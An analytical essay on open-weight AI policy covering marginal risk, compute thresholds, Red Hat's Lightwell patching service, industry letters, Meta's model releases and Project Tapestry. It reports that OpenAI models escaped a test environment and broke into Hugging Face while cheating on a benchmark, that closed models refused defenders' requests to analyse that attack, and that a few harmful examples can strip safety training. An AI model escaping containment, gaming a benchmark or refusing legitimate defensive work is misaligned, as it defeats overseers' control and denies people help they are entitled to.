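The alliance's second argument is that deployers can often prevent harm more easily than the original developer can. The AI Alliance compared summarising a restaurant's lunch options with summarising threats from a terrorist organisation. The model does the same thing in both cases, but a mistake in the second could be far more serious, and only the deployer knows which job the model has. This is a strong argument about accidents. For example, a hospital can require a doctor to check every summary, but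 the developer may not know that the hospital exists.

It is much weaker for deliberate misuse, because then the deployer is the attacker. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights, and attackers can train it away. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the open-weight developer Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI in November 2026, reviews the evidence. A small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, and the model itself can generate them. Some developers try to make models forget dangerous knowledge, but researchers have defeated leading methods by retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples. Deployers can also weaken the safeguards by accident when they train a model on ordinary data.

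The largest models are expensive to run and retrain, so for them this threat comes mainly from well-resourced groups. But if one such group removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result, anyone who can run the model can use the altered version.

The best defence described in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* is to filter hazardous material out of the training data before training begins. Models trained this way resist later tampering far better than models patched afterwards, and they do no worse on unrelated tasks. However, a user can still give the model a dangerous document and ask for help with it. Only the developer can do the filtering, and it has to happen before any deployer is involved. It therefore makes sense to ask more of deployers, as the alliance wanted, but they can't replace the developer in preventing the worst kinds of misuse.

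Closed models have weaknesses here too. Users can trick them into giving forbidden answers, and some developers let customers retrain them through an online service. But unlike the developer of an open model, the developer of a closed model can respond when it discovers the problem.

### Compared with what?

The alliance's third argument is that rules should address marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists. If a model only repeats what is in a library book, withholding it protects nobody. Most participants in the debate, including the NTIA, accept this principle, but estimates of marginal risk depend heavily on what the model is compared with.

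In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 people a year try to write damaging malware. With only web search, 20 would succeed; with closed models, 30 would, because some would get past the safeguards; and with the open models already in circulation, 45 would. A developer now wants to release a better open model, with which 50 would succeed.

| Baseline | Successes without the new model | Successes it adds |
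|---|---|---|
| Web search | 20 | 30 |
| Closed models | 30 | 20 |
| Earlier open models | 45 | 5 |

The same release adds 30, 20 or 5 successful attacks, depending on the comparison. The last figure is the most relevant for deciding whether to release this model, because blocking it would not remove the older models from anyone's computer. The NTIA accounted for this in its test, which counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from closed models, the risk from other technology, and the risk from open models already released.

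The test can miss accumulating risk when regulators apply it repeatedly. If developers release six models in a row and each adds five successes to the one before, every increase looks minor, but the total rises from 45 to 75. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns about this and advises developers to review the cumulative trend as well as each release. The NTIA also cautioned that distributing an unsafe open model is not wise just because other systems are equally unsafe.

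SB 1047 already contained a version of the test. It excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model. The baseline therefore included web search and small open models but not earlier models above the size threshold, which would have limited this kind of gradual increase. The alliance did not mention the exclusion in its statement supporting a veto.

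Reliable measurements were scarce during these disputes. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* examined seven studies of misuse and found that six had not fully assessed marginal risk. It tentatively judged that open models added considerable risk in making fake sexual images of real people, but little in automatically finding software flaws. The second judgement assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers, and AI systems that find such flaws have since made that assumption less certain.

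The alliance also asked for rules that do not single out one type of model. In their framework, Concordia AI and the leading open-weight developer Z.AI instead recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because more people can modify it and nobody can withdraw it.

### Measuring models by computing power

The fourth argument concerns computing-power thresholds, such as the 10^26 operations in SB 1047. In its letter on the RAISE Act, the AI Alliance called computing power "a bad proxy for actual risk". Developers keep finding ways to do more with less computation, so a model below the threshold today may be more capable than one that was above it two years ago. Newsom had made a similar point, and NIST's second draft supports it in part. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (U.S. AI Safety Institute, 2025) describes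 computing power as a useful guide in some cases, but an imprecise one with an uncertain relationship to misuse.

A threshold is therefore a poor measure of danger, but SB 1047 used it only to decide whose models needed a closer look. A developer can estimate the computing power before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do. Large developers would then have had to assess the actual risks, and everyone else could have ignored the bill. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* estimated that training the whole Llama 2 series would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices, a small fraction of the $100 million in the bill. The state could also have updated the computing threshold every year from 2027 to deal with some of the drift.

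Without a cut-off like this, a state would have to test every model for dangerous abilities or rely on developers to say which of their own are dangerous. Testing every model would be hardest on the start-ups and universities that the alliance wanted to protect. In its letter, the alliance suggested no other way for New York to choose among models.

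## Open models and software security in 2026

In May 2026, at Red Hat Summit in Atlanta, Hicks argued that companies should build their AI on an open foundation. He said the most successful would be "the ones that build on the right foundation", not necessarily those that spent the most or moved the fastest. His main evidence was Red Hat's own experience. According to Fierce Network's *Red Hat: AI's foundation must be open source*, the company began with frontier models, the most capable available, and then checked where open-weight models could replace them. It went from 10 AI agents to 200. In one agent system, Deep Research, 85 per cent of calls now went to open-weight models on Red Hat's own infrastructure. Hicks said this was more efficient and had improved the results, because a company that owns both the model and the infrastructure can tune them to its own work.

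The 85 per cent is a share of the calls in one system, and calls differ a lot in difficulty. An agent might make dozens of easy calls to summarise documents and one hard call to plan the work, so most of the hard calls could be in the other 15 per cent. The figure is still some evidence that a company can do much of its routine AI work without a closed model.

### How Lightwell works

The same month, IBM and Red Hat announced Project Lightwell, a service that repairs open source software for businesses. They said that advanced AI was speeding up both the discovery of flaws and attacks that use them. Red Hat cited Anthropic's report that its Mythos Preview model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open source software. IBM and Red Hat committed $5 billion and more than 20,000 engineers to the project, though they did not say over how many years.

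Suppose a bank's payment system uses a four-year-old version of a Java library, and someone finds a flaw in it. The library's maintainers fix the newest version, but switching to it might break the payment system because it includes four years of other changes, so the bank would have to test everything first. Lightwell instead adapts the fix to the old version, which programmers call backporting. AI models and engineers write and check the repair. The bank gets a package with a list of its components and a digital signature, which lets the bank confirm who made the package and that nobody has altered it. Red Hat also submits the fix to the library's maintainers.

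So Lightwell probably saves more time on the bank's upgrade and testing than on writing the repair. When IBM and Red Hat began selling the service in July, they offered more than 6,500 repaired packages and expected the catalogue to grow into the millions. The number of packages doesn't show how many customers have installed them or how much sooner they did so.

A second service, Lightwell Clearinghouse Premier, handles flaws that are not yet public. A member reports a flaw and requests a fix for the software version it runs, and the participants keep the flaw secret until an embargo ends. For now, only financial firms can join.

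### Hicks on transparency

In August, Hicks told Millward that AI's ability to find flaws would be good for open source because "transparency drives hygiene". Attackers can read open code too, so its developers have to improve their practices. He said proprietary software has the same problem, but with less visibility. He also thought companies could no longer trust whatever they downloaded from the internet.

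Yet some of the changes he described make open source more secretive, at least for a while. Developers used to describe a flaw openly while they fixed it. That was fairly safe when attacks were difficult to build, but Hicks said that AI had made some of them trivial. Red Hat therefore wants to discuss flaws in smaller, trusted circles and release patches before publishing the details, though the code stays public.

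Even a public fix may give too much away, because it shows a careful reader where the flaw was. In October, the research group Epoch AI tested GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3 turned the fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each.

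Releasing patches to customers before the public is a sensible response to this, but it favours companies that pay for early access. If Lightwell's customers install a patch before it appears in the public code, they are already protected when an attacker reads it there, but a charity that uses the same library for free may not be. Red Hat's policy of sending fixes back to the maintainers eventually helps the charity, though AI has made the wait more dangerous.

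### From code to model weights

Hicks was talking about code, and his argument is much weaker for model weights, because nobody can recall them once they are released. GLM 5.3's attacks on those flaws stop working once users install the Firefox update, but attackers can still use the model to write new ones. Publicity about a Firefox flaw pushes Mozilla to fix it, but attackers can also use reports of GLM 5.3's skill to choose which model to download.

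Defenders can still repair the software that the model attacks, and they can use open models to help. Lightwell uses both frontier and open models. For software, openness could have the effect Hicks expects if defenders find and install repairs faster than attackers exploit the flaws. That depends on companies installing updates promptly, but Hicks acknowledged in the same interview that enterprises don't run the latest software.

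### The July letter and the Open Secure AI Alliance

Red Hat has gone further than Hicks did in August by signing a letter that applies the transparency argument to model weights. The letter appeared on 24 July 2026, after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs it accused of copying American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

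The first version, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, had 25 signatories, including IBM, Meta, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, but not Red Hat. By 3 August there were more than 270, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed Red Hat but not the AI Alliance.

The signatories accepted that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They compared AI with open source software, which they said had shown that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". They asked the government to pay for shared datasets and testing tools, widen access to computing power and avoid premature restrictions on open models.

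Three days later, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which is separate from the AI Alliance, to develop open tools for cybersecurity. Red Hat, IBM and Microsoft were partners from the start. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* presents Lightwell as IBM and Red Hat's contribution. The two companies were already selling it, so joining may not have required any new work. StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not join. Neither Meta nor the AI Alliance is among the partners Nvidia named.

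Nvidia said that the world needs both open and closed models, and asked policymakers to treat open models and tools as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Its best example was an attack on Hugging Face that month. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. When Hugging Face asked commercial closed models to analyse the attack, they refused, apparently because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.2 on its own computers, and used it to examine more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion.

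The incident shows that keeping weights private doesn't make a model harmless, and that defenders benefit from a model that no outside company can switch off. It is weaker evidence that developers should release the weights of their most capable models, because GLM 5.2 was good enough for the job without being the best model available, and closed developers could solve the refusal problem by giving vetted defenders fewer restrictions.

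### The closed developers' replies

OpenAI and Google signed the letter over the following weekend. Two days before it appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had put the two companies on the same side of the debate. OpenAI's signature doesn't necessarily mean that it changed its mind. A company can oppose prohibition and premature restrictions, as the letter does, while worrying about particular releases and keeping its own best models closed.

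Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He saw little use in stopping American businesses from using Chinese models, because legitimate American businesses are not the likely attackers. He wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

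Amodei agreed with the letter about competition and customers' control. He disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and his main example was biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. This is a serious objection to arguing from software, where a company can install a patch in minutes.

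Amodei's proposal treats open and closed models alike, but like California's SB 1047, it would probably burden open developers more because they cannot rely on filters after release. He also wanted testing to determine whether access helps attackers or defenders more, but tests before release mostly measure what a model can do, not how quickly hospitals or software companies can respond.

Each side's position suits its business. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI earn money by selling access to proprietary models, while Nvidia benefits from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. Red Hat's interest is similar to Nvidia's because it sells software for running open models.

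### Meta closes its models and reopens some

Hicks's 2024 case for open AI relied on companies like Meta continuing to give away their models' weights, but Meta later stopped doing this with its leading models. In July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited the risks of superintelligence and wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*). The models that followed the openly released Llama series included Muse Spark, whose weights Meta did not release, and Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model in early August 2026.

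Five days later, on 10 August, Meta changed course and released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a personal computer. It also promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) notes that Muse Glimmer has an Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open source licence without Llama 2's limit on large companies.

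Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, the same day. He asked whether superintelligence would be "centralized and restricted to a few institutions" or available to everyone, and he considered concentrated control the biggest risk. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control* (2026), he also promised that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for model releases and review whether releases met them.

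Muse Spark was the more important half of the announcement because a model for personal computers does little to spread control of the most capable systems. On the day, however, Muse Spark was only a promise. Patience gave a commercial explanation for the new policy, which he saw as a way for Meta to distribute its AI on hardware it does not control.

Red Hat has become less dependent on Meta. At the 2026 conference, Hicks praised Nvidia's Nemotron models and IBM's Granite. Nvidia's reason for giving models away is easier to rely on than Meta's, because people who run them need chips, which Nvidia sells. But a company that builds on any of these models still depends on the developer to release the next one.

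### Project Tapestry

The AI Alliance's answer to this dependence is Project Tapestry, in which many organisations would train a model together. Suppose a university in India and another in Australia each have texts that they cannot send abroad. They start with copies of the same model, and each trains its copy on its own texts, using its own computers. They share the resulting weights but not the texts. The system merges the two sets of weights, and both universities continue training the merged model. Each can later adapt the shared model into a version that it owns and controls. Partners can also contribute less sensitive data to a common collection.

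The project has completed two small trials so far. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* page, four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained and tuned shared models without moving their training data. The partners included BharatGen in India and Monash University in Australia. The alliance announced the results on 1 September 2026.

When the researchers halved how often the sites merged their weights, keeping the total amount of training the same, the result was about a third worse. Unequal computing power also caused a problem, because the Indian site had more of it, finished its data first and merged only a couple of updates from the Australian site. In a larger group, the best-equipped members could end up training mostly alone. The system coped well with lost connections, since a site could continue from the last update it had received.

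The alliance also reported a setback for one of Tapestry's main aims, letting countries build models that reflect their own priorities. Further training on culturally specific material changed a model's answers to surveys about values but did not significantly change its behavior in open-ended use.

The alliance scheduled a small first base model for the end of 2026 and early practical uses for the first half of 2027. A frontier-scale model would follow in summer 2027 at the earliest, if the project can get enough computing power, data and money. The alliance wants that model to outperform every other, a goal far beyond trials at four sites. The next stage covers training across more sites, cultural alignment and data governance, but has no separate workstream on testing for dangerous abilities. That matters little for a small model but would be a serious omission at the frontier, especially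 since the alliance says no single authority controls the training. The alliance does not name Red Hat among the participants.

### How far open models are behind

Other open-weight models are already close to the frontier. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap on Epoch's index of general ability was 8 points, about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

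The gap is somewhat longer in cybersecurity. On 16 October, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months, with GLM 5.3 as the strongest open-weight model. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months for GLM 5.2, down from an estimate of six to ten months in its earlier internal tests. The two groups use different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap grew between July and October.

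In 2024, the NTIA advised watching closed models for early warning. By these numbers, that warning now comes about six months before an open model acquires the same ability in cybersecurity. Within that time, somebody has to discover the dangerous ability in a closed model and a government has to decide what to do. New York's RAISE Act took about six months just to go from the legislature's vote to the governor's signature.

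Some of the warning time has already passed. AISI said that in April 2026 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever seen. If open models followed with the usual delay, people would have been able to download something similar by about November, though such a large jump may take longer to match. The Firefox test also provides the kind of evidence the NTIA lacked. It shows that an open model can produce practical attacks cheaply, but not that criminals have used it to do so.

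The case for waiting is therefore weaker than it was in 2024. But an American ban would not be a good substitute, because it would not stop Z.ai from publishing its next model or attackers from downloading it. Amodei acknowledged a similar difficulty with his own proposal, saying that safety testing would have to be global and include China. Defenders who can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws have a half-year head start, so faster patching is valuable whatever governments decide about model weights.
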